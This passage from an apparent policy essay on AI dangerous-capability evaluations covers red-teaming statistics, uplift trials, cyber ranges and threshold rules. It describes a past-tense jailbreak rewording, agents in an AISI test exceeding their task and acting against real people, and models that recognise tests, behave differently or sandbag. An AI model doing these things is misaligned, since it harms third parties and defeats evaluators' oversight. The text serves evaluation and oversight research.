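Red-teamers attack a particular model and change their tactics according to its answers, which a fixed benchmark can't do. A successful attack shows that the model or its safeguards can fail in that way. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) calls such findings existence proofs and distinguishes them from evidence that a model helps a whole population of non-experts, which requires a comparison with people who don't have the model.

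The harder problem is to interpret a search that finds nothing. The red team in the imaginary file made 300 attempts to get help with an attack, and all of them failed. Suppose that every attempt had the same probability of success, p, and that the attempts were independent. The chance that all 300 would fail is then (1 − p)^300. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this chance equal to 5%:

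(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The 95% upper bound is therefore about 1% per attempt. A handy approximation is to divide three by the number of clean attempts.

A 1% success rate would still be high for a popular service. Someone who tried about 70 times would have an even chance of succeeding at least once, and 10,000 people who tried once each would succeed about 100 times. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million attempts without a success.

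The calculation also assumes random, independent samples, which red-teaming does not provide. It would suit a factory inspector who picks components at random from a production line, because those components represent the rest. Red-teamers choose their attacks, and people with similar training tend to choose similar ones. If each of the ten specialists spent all 30 of their attempts on small variations of one idea, the total is closer to 10 independent attempts than 300. With 10 attempts, the same formula gives an upper bound of 26%.

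Real attackers learn from each refusal and share what works. Once someone publishes a successful jailbreak, others can copy it, and attackers' success rate may jump from almost zero to almost 100% until the company blocks the method, so no fixed success probability p describes this. Bengio and colleagues mention that rewording a harmful request in the past tense can bypass a model's safety training. A red team that hadn't thought of this could make thousands of present-tense requests and learn nothing about this weakness.

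If an automated red team draws its attacks at random from a fixed collection, the 1% bound is valid for that collection but not for attacks outside it. The safest reading of a clean result from human red-teaming is that these people, with this access and this much time, didn't find a way through. Bengio and colleagues warn that such a result doesn't mean the risk is low, since the outcome depends heavily on who the red-teamers are, how many rounds they get and which tools the model has. A regulator should therefore ask for a description of what the team tried and the number of attempts.

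### Uplift studies

In the best uplift studies, experimenters randomly assign people to work with or without the model. This makes it unlikely that the two groups differ much in skill, so a large difference in results probably comes from the model. These studies provide the most direct evidence for thresholds about helping novices. But *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that the word "uplift" doesn't by itself specify a study design or the effect to be estimated. A threshold therefore has to name the people, the task and the comparison.

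In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public trial of this kind in a physical biology laboratory. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction on tasks that stand in for the practical skills a novice would need in a dangerous project. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Staff assessed the work without knowing which group it came from.

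The researchers had specified in advance that the main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people in the group with models did so (5.2%), compared with five in the other group (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with the models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

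The results showed some signs of benefit. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the group with models than in the other group. Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all the tasks in an analysis they added afterwards, and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The main comparison is imprecise because hardly anyone finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

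Whether this evidence can support a threshold depends on where the threshold is set. If the threshold were a tripling of novices' chance of completing the core tasks within eight weeks, the trial would support the claim that mid-2025 models had not crossed it, because the interval ends at 2.62. The trial couldn't settle the question for a threshold set at a doubling. A regulator could also state the threshold in percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference between the groups is roughly −10 to +7 points, which excludes a gain of 15 points, METR's example of a larger effect that a future trial might find.

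Neither claim extends to later models, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The trial also can't support a claim about Anthropic's second biological threshold, because that threshold concerns replacing scarce specialists and all the participants were novices. It didn't test a whole project either, since the researchers supplied the materials and kept the tasks separate. More capable users might have got more help from the same models. The participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the group with models never uploaded an image, although doing so might have helped them find mistakes. For this reason, Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case.

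Computer-based studies can produce very different results from laboratory trials. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The odds of a correct answer were about four times as high (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). This is compatible with the laboratory trial, because answering questions and writing code require different skills from bench work. But if the threshold said only "significant uplift", a company could choose whichever kind of study suited it.

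Gupta and colleagues, many of whom work at Amazon, fixed their criteria before the results came in. They defined who counted as a non-expert, which attacks were in scope and what statistical result would count as material uplift. Non-experts then wrote attack plans with or without a model, and one group wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had produced them. In some cases they rated the instructions as equivalent to an expert's, but the statistical comparison confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. That result supports the claim that the model helped non-experts write better plans in that field, but it doesn't show that they could have carried out the plans.

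Small trials are cheaper but often give inconclusive results. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one in which the company Reflection compared its new model, Beam, with Kimi K3 as a source of help for a novice planning a biological attack. The result wasn't statistically significant, and Reflection used it as one input when assessing how much risk releasing Beam would add. A small trial that finds no significant difference can't show that two models are equally helpful. And because the comparison group also had a strong AI model, the trial couldn't measure how much more Beam helps than an ordinary internet search.

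Uplift studies usually don't account for the differences between volunteers and real attackers. An attacker may be more motivated than a paid student, may already have the relevant skills and may work for years. Volunteers are easier to find when the threshold concerns novices, so evidence about experts will probably remain more limited.

### Cyber ranges

In "The Last Ones", one of AISI's cyber ranges, the model starts with access to a simulated company network of about 20 machines and has to work through 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The testers repeat the exercise several times.

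Completing a range is strong evidence that a model can plan and carry out a long attack on a similar network without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports the newest result: both Astra models solved the institute's hardest range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers didn't deliberately plant a way in, so the models had to find their own. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows their capability. A member of the public who asked the same models for the same attack might not succeed.

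A model that stops halfway is harder to interpret. AISI points out that how far a model gets doesn't show whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. This matters because a human criminal could supply what is missing. A model that loses track of the plan after step 11 may be harmless by itself but very useful to someone who can do step 12. Models also get further with more computation, and AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau, so a failure shows only that the model couldn't finish within the test's compute budget.

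Ranges can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because few of them have anyone defending the network. AISI's earlier ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) describes open ranges in which the attacker faces defences. In June, the systems tested there often fell for decoys, left warning signs and performed inconsistently between runs. The leading models have improved since, but an undefended range can't reveal weaknesses of this kind. If a threshold refers to attacks on well-defended organisations, the range needs defenders.

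### Incident and usage records

Companies keep records of how people use their models, and typically search those records for signs of misuse with automated filters and human investigators. A confirmed incident is the most concrete evidence available, because it shows that something went wrong outside a planned test, with real people and the safeguards actually in use.

*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes such an incident at AISI. In a small number of runs of a cyber evaluation, AI agents with internet access went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. This proves that the behaviour is possible under those conditions, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations without knowing that rate, until it had tightened its controls. A single incident can justify a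 temporary measure like that, even if it would be weak evidence for a permanent ban.

To estimate the rate of misuse, regulators need to know how much people used the model and what share of incidents anyone noticed. Twenty cases in a thousand conversations is a far higher rate than twenty in a billion. Bengio and colleagues report that AI-assisted scams, fraud and blackmail are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited.

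A clean record is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. The experts in the imaginary file put the annual chance of a billion-dollar attack at 1 in 1,000, with a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50. If the true figure were 1 in 1,000, the chance of a year without such an attack would be 99.9%. If it were 1 in 50, the chance would still be 98%, so a quiet year barely helps to distinguish between them. Near misses and smaller attacks are more useful because they happen often enough for a change in their frequency to be noticeable.

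The main gap in incident records is use that nobody observes. Victims may never learn that an attacker used AI, and developers have no records when people run downloaded models on private computers. An open-weight model could therefore have fewer recorded incidents than a monitored service while causing more harm.

### Expert judgement

Regulators can ask specialists for probabilities when a relevant quantity can't be tested, such as how many people would attempt an attack if a model made it easier. In a structured exercise, the specialists usually answer separately, see one another's estimates or reasons, and then have a chance to revise. The result is evidence of what the specialists believe. A high estimate, for example, supports the claim that they see a plausible route to harm.

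Experts can rarely compare such beliefs with an outcome, but the laboratory trial made this possible. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the share of trial participants who would finish the core tasks. The respondents were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions in general.

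| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Median virology expert | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The people who knew most about the work made the least accurate predictions, but 17 virologists and one trial are too few to conclude that forecasters are better than specialists in general. The median forecast for the group with models was about five times too high, which shows that pooling many opinions won't remove an error that most of the experts share.

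Estimates of actual harm varied far more. Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. After the respondents saw the trial results and one another's forecasts, the range narrowed considerably and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They may have learned something or just moved towards the group, and nobody can tell which from the agreement alone. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts among the obstacles to modelling AI risk.

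Experts can also overlook the same things as testers. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), an early paper on testing for dangerous capabilities, lists unknown threats as a limitation of evaluation. If nobody has imagined a kind of attack, experts won't estimate its probability and testers won't look for it.

### What the imaginary file supports

The company's file has evidence about capability, safeguards, help to novices and expert opinion. It has no range result, so the regulator doesn't know whether the model can carry out a whole attack by itself. It also has no propensity test, and none of the other results can show whether the model would start an attack nobody asked for.

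| Method | What a positive result supports | What a negative result supports | What the file supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | The model can do tasks of this kind under the test conditions | These testers didn't get the model to do them | Without safeguards, the model can solve roughly 76–87% of similar tasks. This doesn't establish that it can attack a real network |
| Red-teaming | The model or its safeguards can fail in this way | This team found no failure with the time and access it had | Ten specialists found no way past the safeguards in two weeks. The 1% bound would require independent attempts that represent real attacks |
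| Uplift study | The model helps people like these with this task | For these people and this task, a gain above the top of the interval is unlikely | A gain of more than 34 percentage points is unlikely. The model may make no difference or may more than double success |
| Cyber range | The model can carry out a whole attack on a similar network | The model didn't finish within the budget it had | Nothing, because nobody ran this test |
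| Incident and usage records | The harm or near miss has happened in practice | Nobody detected and reported one | Nothing yet, because the model isn't on the market |
| Expert judgement | Specialists see a plausible route to harm | Specialists see no likely route | The specialists' best guess is 1 in 1,000 a year, with a 200-fold range. No observed outcome confirms it |

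## What a test must satisfy before a threshold can rest on it

The imaginary company's score of 82% can support a threshold only if the test that produced it meets eight requirements. A test that fails even one of them can put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. Appendix 3 of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which sets out how signatories must test a model during a full risk assessment, covers most of these requirements.

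| Requirement | Meaning | Appendix 3 of the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | The test measures what the threshold is about | Requires "internal validity" and "external validity" |
| Capability elicitation | Testers bring out the best performance the model is capable of | Requires state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches the relevant attackers |
| Fixed budget and setup | Every model gets the same computation, tools and starting position | Requires an adequate compute budget, but no fixed one |
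| Room at the top | A better model can still get a higher score | No requirement |
| Enough trials | Chance is unlikely to decide the result | Requires a budget that allows re-runs, but no minimum number |
| Reproducibility | Another team can repeat the test and get a similar result | Requires it, without saying how to show it |
| Resistance to gaming | Neither the company nor the model can improve the result without reducing the danger | Requires testers to minimise the risk that the model deceives them |
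| Independence | The tester doesn't answer to the company | Requires independent external evaluators, with two exceptions |

The Code is most specific about people, time and access. It says that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods, and that testers should, as appropriate, get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. It says much less about the numbers that determine whether a result crosses a threshold, such as how many times to run a test and how much computation to allow.

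### Construct validity and xAI's two limits

xAI, the company behind the Grok models, did something unusual and published numerical limits for releasing a model. In the December 2025 version of its safety framework, xAI (2025) said that a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry, and that its dishonesty rate must stay below 1 in 2 on MASK, a public benchmark. The first limit concerned weapons and the second concerned loss of control.

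The restricted queries came from an internal benchmark that xAI built with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The limit measures safeguards rather than capability, because it counts every answer, whether or not it is correct or useful. It also treats every query alike, so a model could refuse 96 queries out of 100, answer the four that would help an attacker most, and still meet the limit. Even at a rate of 1 in 20, someone who keeps asking would have a better than even chance of getting at least one answer in 14 independent tries.

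Refusals in a chat may not carry over to other uses. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that the model complied with almost no harmful requests in a chat test, and with only 1–2% when users added jailbreaks. But on AgentHarm, a benchmark that tests whether a model will carry out malicious tasks with tools, it violated the policy in 30% of cases. These tests didn't use the restricted queries, for which the card gives no separate figure.

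MASK tests whether a model says what it believes. Testers put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, ask about the same fact in a neutral setting, and compare the two answers. xAI counts a lie only if the model's beliefs are consistent and it explicitly contradicts them, so a model that dodges the question or has no stable belief doesn't add to the dishonesty rate. On xAI's modified version of the test, Grok 4 lied in 43% of cases and Grok 4.20 in 27%. Both rates are within the limit, which would also allow a rate of 49%. xAI gives no MASK result for Grok 4.20's multi-agent mode because the test interferes with the instructions that mode relies on.

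It is hard to see why the limit should be half, or how it relates to losing control of a model. A model that lies easily is harder to supervise, so *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique of the first version, goes a little too far in arguing that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which a model pursues harmful aims of its own. But xAI's own results partly support the critique. Grok 4.20 is further inside the honesty limit than Grok 4, and the company thinks this may be because it follows instructions better. The company says better instruction-following also made the model more vulnerable to system prompts (an operator's standing instructions) that encourage misuse. In tests with such prompts, the rate of misuse was 16% for Grok 4 and 32% for Grok 4.20.

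The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, compared xAI's limits with the EU Code and found that the limits weren't tied to any threat scenario or particular safeguard. Construct validity depends on that link. Whoever sets a limit should be able to name the harm and the step towards it that the test represents, and explain why a model that fails the test makes that step easier.

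The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June drops both the 1 in 20 and the 1 in 2 limits. It refers instead to unnamed benchmarks, risk tiers and "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". xAI had good reason to drop a poor measure, but because the tests are unnamed and the judgement is an overall one, outsiders can no longer check whether xAI meets its standard, as they could with at least the MASK limit.

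The choice of what to measure can also decide the outcome. A February 2025 draft from xAI (2025) tentatively set the threshold on a virology benchmark at "X% (e.g. 15%)". The average expert scored about 22% on that benchmark, and Grok 4.20 scored 54% with its safeguards off. The model would have failed by a wide margin if xAI had made the example figure a limit on raw capability.

### Elicitation and a fixed setup

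Good elicitation means giving a model whatever helps it, which can conflict with the equal treatment that a fair comparison requires. In its suite of short hacking tasks, AISI caps each model at 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per task and gives it only simple software for using tools. AISI acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. Under the cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time. It wasn't fully reliable on the sixth until AISI removed the cap, and then it solved that one every time too. A regulator who saw only the capped result would have wrongly concluded that the model lacked the skill to solve the sixth task reliably.

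AISI keeps the cap because it makes results from different years comparable. A regulator needs both fixed runs, which show how the model compares with the threshold and with earlier models, and open-ended runs, which show what a determined attacker could get out of it. The Code mainly requires open-ended runs. Testers must at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model, for example by training it further or giving it better tools. This is the right standard for safety, but two companies that follow it may use very different budgets and publish scores that can't be compared.

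Fixing a test's setup includes fixing the model's starting position. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, in all 12 runs, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave the model a head start. The model is clearly a strong hacker, but a regulator can't treat 12 out of 12 as its success rate on the range as AISI intended it.

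Earlier runs can also contaminate later ones. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes an AI model that saved time and money by using the progress a different model had already made on the same target. RAND warns that if an organisation only partly repairs its systems after an attack, AI agents may be able to exploit them faster and more cheaply than benchmarks suggest. The finding is also a reason for testers to restore the target before every run, since otherwise the second model gets credit for the first one's work.

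### Room at the top of the scale

A test can't measure further improvement once the best models get nearly everything right. The leading models solve about 93% of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, so Anterola and colleagues excluded it from their candidates for measuring cyber risk. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Zero Energy reached this point even faster. AISI's token cap also helps, because without it the models succeed so often on the short tasks that AISI can't calculate how their abilities are growing. But results under the cap provide little evidence of what the models can do without it.

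A perfect score can still show that a model has crossed a threshold. If a regulator set the threshold at "completes Zero Energy more than half the time", 12 successes in 12 fair runs would be enough, because the 95% confidence interval would start at about 74%. But the regulator would not learn how far the model had exceeded the threshold, or whether the next model was more dangerous.

A benchmark can also hide the difference between two models when both score close to the maximum. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, this happened with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on many of the benchmarks people first used to compare them. The two models looked similar, although the released version of Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits.

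Under Appendix 2 of the Code, a company doesn't need external evaluators for a new model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already passed a full assessment. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on state-of-the-art lightweight benchmarks. A much more capable model could meet that condition if the reference model already scores near the maximum. The Code partly guards against this by requiring a margin for measurement error and by ruling out the exemption when there is a known difference in capabilities that could materially raise the risk. But a company can't know about a difference that its tests are too easy to reveal. The AI Office could close this gap by rejecting any benchmark on which the reference model already scores close to the maximum.

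### How many trials a cyber-range threshold needs

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold for cyberattacks based on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Testers would fix the budget at 100 million tokens, use the same software for every model and announce the number of trials in advance. A company would have to strengthen its safeguards once the lower confidence bound on its model's rate of completing all 32 steps exceeded zero. This threshold is the lowest of several proposed levels and doesn't depend on the paper's separate estimates of harm.

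| Model | Release | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 (with 10 million tokens) | 0/10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0/15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0/10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0/10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2/10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6/10 |

Anterola and colleagues prefer a threshold of zero over a figure such as 5%, because someone would have to justify the 5%. No model had completed the range before 2026, so they regard the first completion as a real change in what AI can do. They state the rule as a confidence bound so that it doesn't depend on "a single noisy draw".

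The bound doesn't achieve that. They use the Clopper–Pearson method, in which the lower end of a 95% interval is the true success rate, L, at which a result at least as good as the observed one would have a 2.5% chance of occurring. Suppose that a model succeeds once in n trials. The chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − L)^n, so:

1 − (1 − L)^n = 0.025

L = 1 − 0.975^(1/n)

With one success in ten trials, L is about 0.25%, and with one in a thousand it is about 0.0025%. L shrinks as the number of trials grows but never reaches zero, because a model with a true success rate of zero could not have succeeded. With no successes, L is exactly zero. A single success is therefore always enough to trigger the rule, which could be written more simply as "one success".

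Letting a single success cross a threshold is reasonable if the threshold only triggers stronger safeguards, since one fair completion proves that the model can do the task. But this rule depends heavily on the number of trials, which Anterola and colleagues leave open. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of failing ten trials in a row and going unnoticed.

| True success rate | Chance that ten trials produce no success | Trials needed for a 95% chance of at least one success |
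|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |

The formula for the red team's failed attempts also applies to these models. Claude Opus 4.5 failed all 15 of its runs, which is still compatible with a true success rate as high as about 18%. For the models that failed all ten of their runs, the true rate could be as high as about 26%. Anterola and colleagues list a success rate below 5% for all three later models that had no completions, but their data don't support this, because it would take 59 runs without a success.

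A company that wants to avoid the threshold has a reason to run few trials. Announcing a small number in advance doesn't fix this, so the regulator should choose the number, based on the lowest success rate it would be unwilling to miss. Cost is probably not the main obstacle. According to Thesis9, the quickest Astra run on Zero Energy took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computation. At that price, 59 runs would cost about $3,000, although failed runs that use the whole budget would cost more, and staff have to check the results.

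A regulator who wants protection against a fluke could instead require the lower bound to exceed a positive number. With ten trials and a bound of 5%, a model would need at least three successes. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that AISI first counted 2 successes in 10 trials for GPT-5.5, which gives a lower bound of 2.5%. Later in May AISI put the figure at 3 out of 10, which gives 6.7%. GPT-5.5 would have crossed the threshold on the second count but not the first, while both counts meet the simple rule of one success. This is a good argument for the simple rule, provided there are enough trials.

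The token budget matters as much as the number of trials. Anterola and colleagues report gains of up to 59% when the budget rises from 10 million to 100 million tokens, so a result holds only for the budget tested. GPT-4o's average in the table comes from a tenth of the budget, so it isn't comparable with the others.

Later results have already exceeded this level. A newer version of Mythos Preview also finished Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial range, and both Astra models beat Zero Energy. The lowest level can still identify weaker models that need safeguards, but it can't distinguish between the strongest ones.

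Extra trials on one range also measure only how reliably a model attacks that network. *RangeFactory* (2026) points out that existing ranges rely on a few fixed scenarios written by experts. It presents a system that builds ranges automatically and has produced 1,148 of them, with 287 different attack chains. A regulator would learn more about real attacks from sixty runs spread over thirty networks than from sixty runs on one, though such a mixture would need its own threshold.

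### Reproducibility

When Anterola and colleagues proposed their rule, no independent team had replicated the results on The Last Ones. They still accepted it as their main indicator because it was the closest public measure of a complete attack.

Mythos Preview shows why a test report has to name the exact version of a model. AISI's first result was 3 completions out of 10, and the 6 out of 10 in the table comes from a newer version. These counts alone wouldn't prove that the model improved, because two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time, but the newer version's success on Cooling Tower suggests that it did. Epoch AI explains that some people who called Mythos Preview no better than GPT-5.5 were relying on tests of the early version. Their claim was right for that version, but Anthropic had given its partners a different one.

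The software around a test can make an even larger difference. CyberGym tests whether models can reproduce real security flaws. The best result on its full set of 1,507 tasks was about 20%, according to Anterola and colleagues, but GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on a subset that OpenAI ran with its own internal software. Both figures may be correct, but companies would reach or miss a regulatory threshold of "50% on CyberGym" depending on which tasks and software they used.

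Biological tests have the same problem on a larger scale. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (October 2026) finds that companies' evaluations are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. It attributes this partly to the discretion the current rules give companies. It also finds that the evaluations focus on ordinary public release and less consistently cover programmes that give trusted customers wider access, although such programmes can change the risk considerably. GovAI recommends a standard format for reporting how much a model helps people with biological tasks. This would let a regulator see that one company had compared its model with an internet search and another with an older chatbot, though it wouldn't make weak tests stronger.

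### Gaming and tests that models recognise

A company can game a test by choosing easy tasks, training the model on similar ones or reinterpreting a bad result. The last is easiest to spot if the company published its limit beforehand. When xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programming, it wrote that the MASK results "do not currently pose serious concerns" because it didn't expect people to use the model as a general assistant. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that the framework's limit made no exception for particular uses. An exception may have been reasonable, since a coding tool has fewer occasions to lie to the public, but xAI should have written it into the framework before seeing the score.

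Models can also distort test results. A test often contains clues that it is a test, such as an implausible story or a suspiciously convenient opportunity to misbehave. A model that picks up on them may act differently than it would in ordinary use, and xAI noted in its 2025 framework that this could happen intentionally or unintentionally. In xAI's audit of Grok 4.20, the model said it was being tested 9% of the time. According to the xAI card, it may also have noticed without saying so, so 9% is a minimum for how often it noticed.

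When a model can recognise tests, an alarming result is more informative than a reassuring one. A regulator should still worry if the model attacks a third party during a test it recognises, but can't tell from good behaviour in that test whether the model would behave well elsewhere. Suppose a model breaks a safety rule in 5% of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of the tests, the observed rate is 0.2 × 5%, or 1%. The model would pass a limit of 2% even though its rate in real use was 5%.

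Running more trials doesn't help here, because ten thousand runs would give a precise estimate of 1%, which is still wrong. Testers have to make the tests more realistic or compare the results with records of how the model behaves in actual use.

A related weakness of capability tests is that a model may do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Appendix 3 requires testers to minimise this risk and suggests techniques such as further training, but it can't require them to eliminate it. A company that relies on a reassuring result should therefore explain how it checked for signs that the model had recognised the test.

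### Independence and access

xAI wrote its own limits, tested its models against a benchmark that only it and its partners could see, decided when a result didn't count and later removed the limits. Each step may have been reasonable, but no outsider was in a position to say so.

The Code requires companies to use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff. Besides the exception for similarly safe models, a company is excused if it can't find anyone suitable despite an early search, such as a public call that stays open for 20 business days. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code also forbids companies from undermining an outside test by storing or analysing the evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission. This protects both the evaluators and the test, since a company that had collected the questions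 could train its next model on them.

Independence is hard to define when the company pays the evaluators and controls what they can see. The AI Office discussed a draft scoring system with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026 and published its report on 21 October. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says evaluators should have expertise in the relevant danger and be free from the company's managerial, financial or operational influence. The participants suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence, and the office says its views may still change. The criteria are meant for evaluators that companies hire. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the July workshop expressly left out the experts the Commission may appoint for its own evaluations.

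An independent tester who can use only the public version of a model may learn less than a company employee, who can see the training data and the version without safeguards. But the employee is less independent, because they are paid by the company and may own shares in it. Embedded evaluation aims to combine independence and knowledge by having outside evaluators work with the company for an extended period, with employee-like access to its internal models, systems, staff and documents.

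The AI Office will hold a workshop on this approach in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, leaves open whether evaluators should see training data, incident records and models that the company uses only internally, how long they should stay, and who should grade their qualifications. It also raises the possibility of rotating individual evaluators and imposing cooling-off periods, presumably because people who spend months inside a company may come to share its views.

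The rules on publication will probably matter most for thresholds. The call asks on what grounds a company may redact or delay a report, and whether the report should say if the missing material affects the conclusions. Some secrecy is necessary because a full account of a successful attack could help someone repeat it, but evaluators should at least be free to tell the regulator whether the model crossed the threshold, which version they tested and what access the company refused.

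Access to internal records would also expose problems that a finished test report can hide. A company might run a cyber range 40 times while adjusting the software and then report only the last ten runs, all of them failures. A reader would see only a score of 0/10, but an embedded evaluator could find the other 30 runs in the logs.

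## Rules for combining results from different evaluations

Even with complete logs, a regulator has to decide how to weigh 40 runs on a cyber range against a clean red-team report and an inconclusive uplift study. The simplest rules are to act if any test gives an alarming result, or to act only if every test does. A regulator can also give every model a cheap test and reserve expensive ones for models that look worrying, combine the scores in a weighted index, or use each result to update the probability that the model is dangerous. A looser method is the safety case, which combines evidence by argument instead of by formula.

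Some of these rules need a cut-off for each test. Suppose a regulator chose these for the imaginary company's model:

| Evidence in the file | Cut-off for an alarm | Result | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber benchmark | 75% of tasks | 82% | Yes |
| Red-teaming | One success | 0 in 300 attempts | No |
| Uplift study | Whole 95% interval above zero | −14 to +34 points | No |
| Risk model | Best estimate above 1 in 500 a year | 1 in 1,000 a year | No |

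### Any alarm or every alarm

The regulator acts on this model under the "any" rule, because the benchmark score is above its cut-off, but not under the "all" rule, because the other three results are below theirs.

Both rules can have error rates very different from those of the individual tests. Suppose five independent tests each raise a false alarm for 5% of harmless models and catch 70% of dangerous ones. The chance that a harmless model passes all five is 0.95^5, or about 77%, so the "any" rule stops about 23% of harmless models. The chance that all five tests catch the same dangerous model is 0.7^5, so the "all" rule catches only about 17% of dangerous models.

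A regulator could also require some number of alarms in between:

| Alarms needed, out of five | Harmless models stopped | Dangerous models caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ("any") | 23% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 97% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 84% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 53% |
| 5 ("all") | 0.00003% | 17% |

Requiring two alarms appears to be an excellent compromise when all five tests cover the same danger, as the table assumes. But if one test covers biological weapons, another covers cyberattacks and the rest cover other dangers, a model that is dangerous only in biology should set off only one alarm, and a regulator who waited for a second would usually release it. For separate dangers, the "any" rule is the only sensible one of the two, and the way to limit false alarms is to raise each test's threshold for an alarm. Keeping the overall false-alarm rate at 5% would require a rate of only about 1% on each of the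 five tests, so each test would miss more dangerous models.

The share of alarms that are false also depends on how common dangerous models are. If 5 models in every 100 are dangerous, the "any" rule catches nearly all 5 but also flags about 21 of the 95 harmless ones, so about four in five alarms are false. That many false alarms may be tolerable when an alarm leads to more testing. A ban based on such an alarm would be hard to defend, though this depends on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to flag a harmless one.

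Safety engineers draw the same distinction in fault trees, which are diagrams of how a system can fail. They use an OR gate where one fault is enough to cause the failure and an AND gate where several faults have to coincide. Jackson and colleagues trace the first large-scale use of the method to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. An AND gate is unsuitable for cyberattacks, even though an attacker has to find a flaw, exploit it and avoid detection, because a human criminal can supply a step the model can't perform. A regulator who acted only on models that could perform every step would allow the release of some that could perform most of them.

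Missing tests are a problem under both rules. The imaginary file, for example, has no cyber-range result and no propensity test. A company can lower its chance of an alarm under the "any" rule by running fewer tests, and it could prevent action altogether under the "all" rule by leaving one out. A regulator who uses either rule therefore has to list the required tests and treat a missing result as a reason to act, at least by demanding the test.

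### Tests that share a weakness

The percentages in the table also assume that the tests fail independently, but AI evaluations often don't. The same team may run all five with the same software, and the model may recognise all of them as tests.

Suppose that in 20% of evaluations the testers use such poor software that every test misses a dangerous model. In the other 80%, each test catches 87.5% of dangerous models, independently of the others. Each test still catches 70% overall (0.8 × 0.875), but the combined results are very different:

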